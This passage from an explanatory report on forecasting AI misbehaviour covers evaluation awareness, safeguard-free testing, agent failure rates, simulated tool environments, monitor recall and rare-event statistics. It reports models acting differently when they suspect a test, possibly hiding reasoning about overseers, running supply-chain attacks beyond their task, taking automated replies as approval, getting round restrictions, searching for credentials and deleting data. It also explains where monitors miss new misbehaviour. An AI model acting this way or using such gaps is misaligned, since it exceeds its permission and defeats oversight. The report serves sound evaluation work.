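But these are averages over all turns, and misbehaviour occurs in very few of them. The gap between 5.38% and 5.12% is 260 turns per 100,000, about five times the number of bad turns at the invented service. Suppose the model recognised a replay only on the 50 turns per 100,000 where it would otherwise misbehave, and behaved well on all of them. The forecast would fall to zero, while the detection rate would change by 0.05 percentage points. Comparing detection rates on the kinds of conversation where misbehaviour is likely would be more informative.

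Behaviour can also differ for reasons unrelated to awareness. GPT-5.2's replays of its own traffic contained about a third less harassment than its real replies, perhaps because of the software differences described earlier. This difference could not be seen from the detection rates, which were nearly equal.

The other two measures are also weak because they count only what the model writes down. In eight of the 15 scheming datasets, the monitor never found GPT-5.2 writing about being in an evaluation, although the detector labelled more than 99% of the samples in each as tests. GPT-5.2 may not have thought about it while working, or it may have noticed and not written it down, and these measures can't be used to distinguish the two.

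OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3, an older model. In a scenario that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of capabilities training and the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish the two. Even written metagaming can be hard to spot, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever was checking its work.

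Monitors can also raise false alarms. After manual review, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Part of the 0.12% in the table may therefore be false alarms, although the two samples may come from different models.

Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity as more like a test or more like real use. Given one real prompt and one test prompt, the probe at its best layer in each model scored the real one as more like real use over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet on a thousand test prompts, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it suspected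 a test, and the probe's scores barely correlated with what the models wrote.

This fits the idea that test awareness often doesn't appear in a model's output. But the real prompts came from WildChat and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the probe may partly respond to differences in style. A model's activations can encode that a question looks like an exam question without encoding that the model is being tested.

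### Changing what the model believes

The second factor, $f_r-f_u$, is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real traffic. However, these ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. To measure the actual effect, researchers have to change what the model believes about the test while keeping the task the same.

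The obvious way to change a model's belief about whether it is being evaluated is to tell it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to signal evaluation awareness with a marker in its output. The marker became more common when the system prompt included a sentence calling the scenario an evaluation, and fell to almost zero when the sentence said it was not an evaluation. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a deployed model. Because the marker is an artificial behaviour, the experiment shows how to change a model's belief but not how much real misbehaviour would change as a result.

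Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, also found that telling models they are deployed doesn't always convince them. The researchers asked several models whether they were in an evaluation, and the models answered yes 15% to 55% of the time even when the system prompt described real deployment. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points, and versions that reason before answering said yes more often than versions that don't. A direct yes-or-no question may invite guessing, though, so the models may suspect a test less often when nobody raises the subject.

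Another approach is *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "test" end of their probe. Replies were scored from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of a test, and steering raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This shows a causal effect on what the models wrote about tests, but not on their honesty or safety.

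The evidence is mixed on whether models change how often they misbehave when they detect a test. OpenAI reports that o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to detect tests is only weakly linked to how its behaviour changes, although the paper analyses behaviour in detail for only one model.

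The effect can also go in either direction. If a model behaves better in tests in order to look safe, the tests would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in use. Baek and colleagues suggest that some models may instead misbehave in tests to give safety researchers an interesting result, which would make the tests overestimate that rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that behaviour depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request if it thinks the test is about its capabilities. An evaluator who knows only that a model mentioned a test in 20% of samples therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result upwards or downwards.

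Some evaluators have decided that no adjustment is good enough. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

A company could measure how believing it is being tested affects a model's ordinary misbehaviour by replaying the same conversations twice, once with a sentence saying that this is an evaluation and once with a sentence saying that it isn't. Rare behaviour would require many replies. If the rate fell from 50 to 25 per 100,000, the company would need about 94,000 replies under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would also apply only to a belief that comes from an explicit statement, and a model that infers that it is being tested may react differently.

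### Testing a model without its safeguards

Test results can also differ from real use because the tester ran a different system. Users of a commercial model usually reach it through filters, monitoring and account checks, and testers often switch some of these off. AISI disabled the filters against cyber misuse for its tests in July 2026, which OpenAI said was done to measure the model's underlying capability.

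AISI did the same when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The 29.2% estimates how often Astra completes such an attack in AISI's simulated scenarios without its cyber filters, not how often the released product does so in real use.

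AISI named awareness of the simulation as this test's main limitation. A model that suspects a simulation might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and this test may suffer from both problems. In many runs Astra asked for permission first, and an automated message told it to decide for itself. Sometimes it took this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

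Multiplying the test result by the share of attempts that a filter misses doesn't necessarily give how often the agent succeeds with the filter in place. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 20% of runs and the filter blocks 95% of attempts. If the agent gives up after one attempt, it succeeds in 1% of runs. If it tries up to ten times and the filter's mistakes are independent, it succeeds in 8%.

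The tested system can differ between tests in the same document. OpenAI ran most of the disallowed-content tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card without system-level safeguards, but it tested the model's behaviour towards teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place. The two sets of scores therefore reflect different systems as well as different prompts.

Other features of a test can also make its results differ from behaviour in use. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions made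 the task easier than it would be against a similar network with defenders, but AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

Missing safeguards are easier to deal with than evaluation awareness, because a tester can run the same scenarios again with the safeguards on. The results without safeguards show what the model does if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model, and the results with them are closer to what users would encounter. But a filter's success rate is a form of recall, so it has the same weakness as a grader's recall. Testers can measure it only on attacks they know about, and a model that invents new ones may get past the filter more often.

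## Agents that use tools over long tasks

An AI agent asked to fix a bug may work for an hour before it replies. In that time it can make hundreds of *tool calls*, which are requests to run a command, read a file or query an online service. Under the definition used so far, the whole hour counts as one turn, the same as a one-line answer in a chat. A rate per turn doesn't show how many chances the agent had to do harm. A call can also affect later ones. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file has to do the rest of the task without it.

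### Failures per call, per task and per hour

Suppose the invented service also offers a coding agent that makes 300 calls per task, and that each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. If the calls are independent, the share of tasks with at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{300}\approx 3.0\%.$$

The calls probably aren't independent, since an agent that has ignored an instruction once may well ignore it again. With $n$ calls per task and an average risk of $p$ per call, a task contains $np$ failures on average. If the tasks that go wrong contain $k$ failures each, the share of tasks that go wrong is $np/k$. Here that share is 3% if each bad task has one failure, 0.3% if it has ten, and 0.01% if all 300 calls fail. As long as the average risk per call stays the same, clustering can only lower this share.

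But the average risk per call may be higher in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Suppose a task takes 300 calls, and the risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 for each of the first 100 calls and 5 in 10,000 for each of the other 200. A company that tested the agent only on 100-call tasks would predict failures in 3% of the 300-call tasks, but the true share would be about 10%. In one internal run at OpenAI, a model kept trying where earlier models had given up and found a way around a restriction after an hour, which a half-hour test would have missed.

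Tasks also differ in length. If nine tasks in ten take 20 calls and the tenth takes 2,820, the average is still 300. If every call has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, 2.6% of all tasks contain a failure, but the share is 0.2% for short tasks and 25% for long ones. The overall figure therefore greatly understates the failure rate for someone who uses the agent only for long tasks.

The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison between models. Here are three invented models doing the same tasks, with one failure in each task that goes wrong:

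| | Current model | Faster model | More persistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | 300 | 150 | 900 |
| Hours per task | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Tasks with a failure | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Failures per 100,000 calls | 10 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Failures per 100 hours | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

Measured per call or per hour, the faster model looks twice as dangerous as the current one, but users' tasks go wrong equally often with either. The persistent model looks safer than the current one by both measures, even though it fails on twice as many tasks.

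A rate per task is therefore the best basis for comparing models and for telling users what risk they take when they hand over a job, but it applies only to a particular mix of tasks and instructions. In a version of AISI's supply-chain test described in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

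A rate per call can describe a kind of action, such as how often a deletion command removes the wrong thing, but it misses failures that don't occur in any single call. OpenAI points out that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

A company can use a rate per hour to predict how many incidents it will have to deal with. A hundred copies of the current model running for a week would work 16,800 hours and cause about 250 failures. Time is also the natural unit for always-on agents, such as the "dots" OpenAI introduced in September 2026, because their work has no obvious end at which to count a task.

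### Simulating the tools

A company could try to forecast any of these rates by replaying old tasks with a new model, as it does with chats. The text of a chat usually contains most of what the model needs to write the next reply, but an agent also needs the files, services and accounts that existed at the time, and these have changed since. If the new model's first command differs from the old model's, the old record doesn't show what the computer would have returned in response to the new command.

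The company could let the new model work on live systems, but then it might leak sensitive information or damage something, which is the harm the company is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead have a second language model, the *tool simulator*, write the response to each call. They give it four aids:

- **The original record.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the recorded one. This also preserves failures such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The record helps less once the new model takes a different route.
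- **A copy of the code from the time of the task.** The copy includes files that the user hadn't yet saved to the project's history. It sits in a container, an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands that need no network and return the real output.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** These come from other conversations and show the simulator what a given tool's output normally looks like.
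- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up to work out what a network call would probably have returned, but it can't change anything.

For example, suppose the old model ran some tests and the test server timed out. When the new model runs the same tests, the simulator returns the recorded timeout. The new model then opens a file that the old model never read, and the container supplies the real contents. Next it looks up a bug report, which the simulator fetches through the read-only connection, though someone may have edited the report since the old run. Then the new model tries to delete a folder in cloud storage. The simulator can't safely run that command, so it has to invent a response, perhaps guided by similar commands in the database. The simulator has the least real evidence for dangerous commands like this one, yet a safety forecast depends heavily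 on what the agent does around them.

Replaying a task once may not be enough to reproduce a failure. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the action because of randomness and flaws in the reconstruction. A failure that recurs in 30% of replays has a 17% chance of not appearing in any of five replays.

### Can another model spot the simulation?

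Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that GPT-5.4 had done in Codex for OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A *discriminator*, also based on GPT-5.4, then received the shared beginning of the task and both versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one.

The discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% that guessing would give. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more. AI agents had also improved the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator harder to fool.

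This is a big improvement, and the test was demanding in one respect, since any difference in style between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 could have revealed which run was simulated. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulation that an experienced engineer or a stronger model would notice. In later tests OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, and it mistook the simulated run for the real one less often, 42% of the time for runs by Sol and 42.6% for runs by Astra. The tasks and the tested models had also changed, so a better discriminator is only one possible reason.

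A result near 50% can also hide differences between kinds of task. Suppose half the tasks involve databases and half involve websites. A discriminator that always picked the real run for databases and the simulated run for websites would score exactly 50%, even though it distinguished the two runs every time.

Rare behaviour is a bigger problem, as it was with detection rates for replayed chats, because a simulation could pass this test and still be useless for forecasting dangerous actions. If the discriminator could identify the simulation only in the 0.1% of tasks where the agent does something dangerous, it would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.95% of the time. With 120,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, so the 0.05-point difference from chance would be too small to detect.

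Comparing the rates of misbehaviour directly gives better evidence than the discriminator's score, because those rates are what the company wants to forecast. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in the simulated environment, its rates matched those in real use "just about, within error bars". For the rarest and most serious behaviour, though, error bars are wide enough to include large differences.

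The tested model may also treat a task as a possible test even when the discriminator rates the simulation as realistic. In the simulated tasks for the Astra system card, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the discriminator's score more informative because several models produced the original traffic. That mix does weaken the comparison with 0.76%, but the discriminator's score doesn't measure Astra's evaluation awareness.

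### Forecasts for OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitor grades each simulated final turn for severity from 0 to 4. In OpenAI's recent system cards, level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but that nearly all of the misbehaviour would be low in severity. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. The rate of misbehaviour at severity level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

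If that forecast used all 120,000 tasks, a rate of 0.01% means about 12 flags, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.017%. The models' true rates could therefore differ considerably even though both were measured at 0.01%. The rate also covers only the final turn. If tasks have ten turns, each with the same independent risk, about 0.1% of tasks would contain a level 3 action.

OpenAI forecast more level 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason. When it monitored employees' real use of Sol, it saw "increases of similar magnitude". This is encouraging because it checks a forecast for agents against real use. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based entirely on an older model's traffic. The card's text gives no numbers for either increase,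 so readers can't calculate the forecast's error.

For Astra, OpenAI published the counts behind its claim of roughly half as many severe flags as Sol. Both models redid the final turn of the same 54,218 tasks:

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fall at level 3 or above is 53%. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval from about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, so that written awareness doesn't explain it either. However, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

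Astra's lower monitorability is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, the true rates would be equal only if it caught 42% of Astra's. That would be a very large drop for actions such as deleting data, which are often visible in the tool calls. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without access to the model's reasoning.

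Between the GPT-5.5 and Sol cards, OpenAI changed its severity scale and increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11. The difference between GPT-5.5's 0.01% and Sol's 0.135% therefore doesn't show that severe misbehaviour became 13 times as common.

None of these rates covers all Codex use, even inside OpenAI. Williams and colleagues could use only tasks for which they had the full state of the code, and the Astra forecast required a recoverable workspace and at least one tool call. Tasks that touch many outside systems may be the hardest to reconstruct and the riskiest. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal risk, because employees use the agents differently from customers.

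### Monitoring agents in real use

A company that monitors every task an agent carries out has no sampling error and doesn't need a simulator to learn what happens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, similar to OpenAI's existing internal monitoring. The overview doesn't give the number of tasks monitored or the number flagged, so readers can't calculate a rate from it.

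OpenAI's account of its long-running model also leaves out the number of runs. OpenAI paused internal access after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, then restored limited access with new safeguards. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. If that covered 1,000 independent runs, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 0.3%. With 100,000 runs, the limit would be about 0.003%.

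Before Astra, OpenAI monitored employees' use of Codex and many of its largest training runs. It now also monitors evaluations that use Astra with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so even a perfect count of misbehaviour in employees' coding tasks would not have included the attack.

A monitor can still make mistakes when it checks all traffic. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, the monitor classified 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, ten times each, and recognised the level 3 behaviour 97.6% of the time. Repeating the test on the same transcripts adds little information about other cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the exact 95% interval for recall would start at 84%. On another 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline, it assigned level 3 or above only 69% of the time.

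New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to catch. To simulate one, OpenAI removed the description of a known category from the monitor's prompt and had the monitor grade cases in that category again. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss more than half of the severe cases of a new type. OpenAI was developing extra checks to send reviewers unusual cases from the lower levels.

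To publish a usable rate, a company would need to report the number of tasks monitored, the number of flags at each severity, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, and an estimate of recall. If it also reported total running time, readers could calculate a rate per hour. If staff stop a run after a flag, the company should count only the hours before the stop, because nobody knows what the agent would have done in the rest of the task.

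## Behaviours too rare for the sample to contain

A company that monitors all its traffic learns about a rare failure only after it happens, and before a release the company has only a sample. If the sample contains no cases, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on how common the behaviour is, but that bound may be too high to be reassuring.

To conclude more without grading many more turns, the company has to make an assumption. It can measure how close each sampled query came to producing the behaviour, and assume that the pattern among the riskiest queries continues beyond the sample. Or it can collect bad replies from a copy of the model altered to be less safe, and assume that the copy goes wrong in the same ways as the original.

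### Queries that nearly fail

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query here is everything the model reads before it replies, like the prefix in a replayed conversation. The *elicitation probability* of a query $x$, written $p_x$, is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. The average of $p_x$ over all the queries a service receives is the rate per turn.

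Testing one answer per query can miss behaviour that appears when the same query is answered many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6%, so one answer per request would have made the two models look equally safe, but its figure after 10,000 answers was 64%.

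Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. They forecast three quantities for a set of $n$ queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5.
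- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers every query once. It equals $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_{x_i})$, which is the earlier formula for at least one event, except that each query now has its own probability.

These measures can differ greatly for the same queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.0001 and no query comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

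### Extending a straight line

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In a sample of 1,000 queries, $Q(100)$ is roughly the tenth-highest value and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly the highest. The sample contains no direct information about $Q(100{,}000)$, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They first convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p_x),$$

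which rises with $p_x$ but has no upper limit.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi)=1-\exp(-\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon=e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

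where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. For high scores $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ is then almost exactly $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx-\frac{\psi-\mu}{\beta}=a\psi+b,\qquad a=-\frac1\beta,\quad b=\frac\mu\beta.$$

If the maxima of the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the scores has the same straight-line form, even if the individual scores don't follow that distribution.

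One query in $n$ exceeds the score $\psi_n$, so $S(\psi_n)=1/n$. Substituting this gives $-\ln n=a\psi_n+b$, and therefore

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}=\mu+\beta\ln n.$$

(The paper prints $\ln n-b$ at this step, which is a sign slip.) Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample and then read off $\psi_n$ for a much larger $n$. Converting back to probabilities gives

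$$-\ln Q(n)=e^{-\mu}\,n^{-\beta},$$

so every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same number.

Suppose that the riskiest 1% of the invented service's queries start at an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the riskiest 0.1% start at 0.01. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast repeats that factor:

| One query in | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ | |
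|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 | forecast |

Multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10 at a million, which the score rules out.

On the same line, one query in 47 million has an elicitation probability of at least 0.5, so the invented service would receive about 21 such queries a month. But this forecast depends heavily on the few riskiest queries in the sample. If the riskiest 0.1% had started at 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast would be about 900 a month. If they had started at 0.005, it would be one every four years. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but ten points are still very few.

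The total number of failures depends much less on the far end of the line. If the line also held for ordinary queries, the service's overall rate would be 6.8 per 100,000 turns, and the riskiest 0.001% of queries would cause about 3% of the failures. The extrapolation is therefore mainly useful for estimating worst cases.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics in chemistry and biology. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. Sampling enough replies to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query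 in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

As a comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the sample, not just the riskiest. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

| Quantity | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The straight line was clearly better. It also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Larger samples reduced the typical error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000.

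The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, yet the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these errors probably involve tiny probabilities, because the model was very unlikely to produce the exact sentence. The average absolute error was below 0.02. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million would count as an error of a factor of 1,000 but would hardly change anyone's view of a single query.

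Much of the forecast error is also due to chance. Averaging forecasts of behaviour frequency from many evaluation sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4, but a company with only one evaluation set can't do this.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the replies that contained a keyword from the harmful answer. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically within a factor of 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would elicit such a reply with probability above 0.5. However, a query that causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts will usually show none in 100 replies, so this test provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

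Another experiment used ordinary system prompts instead of harmful requests. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then measured how often it chose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the sample had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 0.5, the average error in the forecast maximum was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal. This advantage is much smaller than the one for harmful requests, and choosing an answer from a list may not predict what a model does when it can act.

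None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. In a separate experiment on choosing between models that generate attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this bias grew with the amount of extrapolation.

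The most important limitation is that the evaluation and deployment queries always came from the same source. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, and the researchers split them at random into evaluation and deployment sets. The tests therefore show how well the method handles more queries, but not how well it handles a different mix of them. A company could draw its evaluation queries from recent traffic or a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but the mix could still change as attackers change their methods and users try new things with a more capable model.

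### Borrowing failures from an altered model

Measuring a small elicitation probability can take tens of thousands of replies to a single query. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number by drawing replies from an altered model that fails more often, then weighting them to match the real model.

Let $P(z)$ be the probability that the real model gives reply $z$ to a query, and $A(z)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(z)$ be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Then

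$$p_x=\sum_z P(z)\,h(z)=\sum_z A(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{A(z)}\,h(z).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's replies, in which each bad reply counts $P(z)/A(z)$ times. With $m$ replies from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat p_x=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P(z_j)}{A(z_j)}\,h(z_j).$$

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator again, applied to replies instead of logged turns. It is unbiased as long as the altered model has some chance of producing every bad reply the real model can produce.

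Suppose that the real model gives a blunt harmful answer to some query once in 100,000 attempts, and the altered model gives the same answer once in ten. Each such answer from the altered model then has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0001. In 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the real model's rate. A sample of 1,000 replies from the real model would have only about a 1% chance of containing the harmful answer.

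Now suppose that the real model also has a second way of going wrong, in which it wraps the harmful information in warnings:

| Kind of harmful answer | Real model, per 100,000 | Altered model, per 100,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Wrapped in warnings | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The true probability is now 5 per 100,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model has only a 2% chance of including an answer wrapped in warnings. In the other 98% of cases, the estimate is about 1 per 100,000, a fifth of the true value. When such an answer does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 201 per 100,000, roughly 40 times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, but almost every one of them is badly wrong. A researcher who sees 100 harmful replies with nearly equal weights has no sign that the sample is missing anything.

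Long replies make the weights more extreme, because the weight of a reply is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word). If every token in a 200-token reply is 10% less likely under the real model than under the altered one, the weight is $0.9^{200}$, less than a billionth. If every token is 10% more likely, the weight is about 190 million.

### What altered models save and what they miss

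*Estimating Tail Risks* makes its altered models by *steering*, which here means weakening the internal activity associated with refusals. Strong steering produces more harmful replies but also more extreme weights, so the paper limits the weights in two ways. The first is to mix the two models' predictions at each token. If the real model supplies half of the mixture, no token can contribute a factor above 2. The second is to have the altered model write only the beginning of a reply and the real model write the rest, so that each later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. The paper chooses the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by trying different settings on a tenth of the requests.

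With these settings, 1,000 replies per request gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the real model. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

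The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the real model's 10,000 replies was harmful. Some of the paper's estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far smaller than any it could check this way. Importance sampling also can't correct the grader's errors, because the estimate approaches the share of the real model's replies that the grader would flag. With the invented service's false-positive rate of 20 per 100,000, the method couldn't establish a failure rate of one in a million.

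A method from May 2026 avoids weights. It blends the real and altered models in different proportions, measures how often each blend fails, and extends the trend to the real model alone. For example, if the failure rate is 10% when the real model makes up 60% of the blend, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, a continued tenfold fall at each step would give 0.01% at 90% and 0.001% for the real model alone. On one small model, the trend was roughly straight on a logarithmic scale for failure rates below 50%. The method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling to identify the harmful requests that the model would occasionally answer, and it also beat importance sampling.

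That test measured how well the method sorted requests, not how accurate the estimated rates were. The method would also miss the second kind of failure in the example above, answers that come with warnings. These don't become more common as the altered model's share grows, so the trend would follow the blunt answers and end near 1 per 100,000.

It therefore matters whether altered models fail in the same ways as real ones, which Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured in *PosteriorBench*. They generated a billion replies from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million for each of 20 ordinary user prompts. They looked for behaviours that a simple text search can find, such as swearing or using a Chinese character in an English conversation. Across the 21 prompt-and-behaviour pairs they chose, the behaviour occurred at rates from about 10% down to 1 in 100,000, so they had hundreds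 of genuine examples of even the rarest behaviour to compare with those that altered models produced.

One of their measures, a form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, shows how well an altered model covers the real model's failures:

$$\text{average over real bad replies of }\ \ln\frac{P(z\mid\text{bad})}{A(z\mid\text{bad})}.$$

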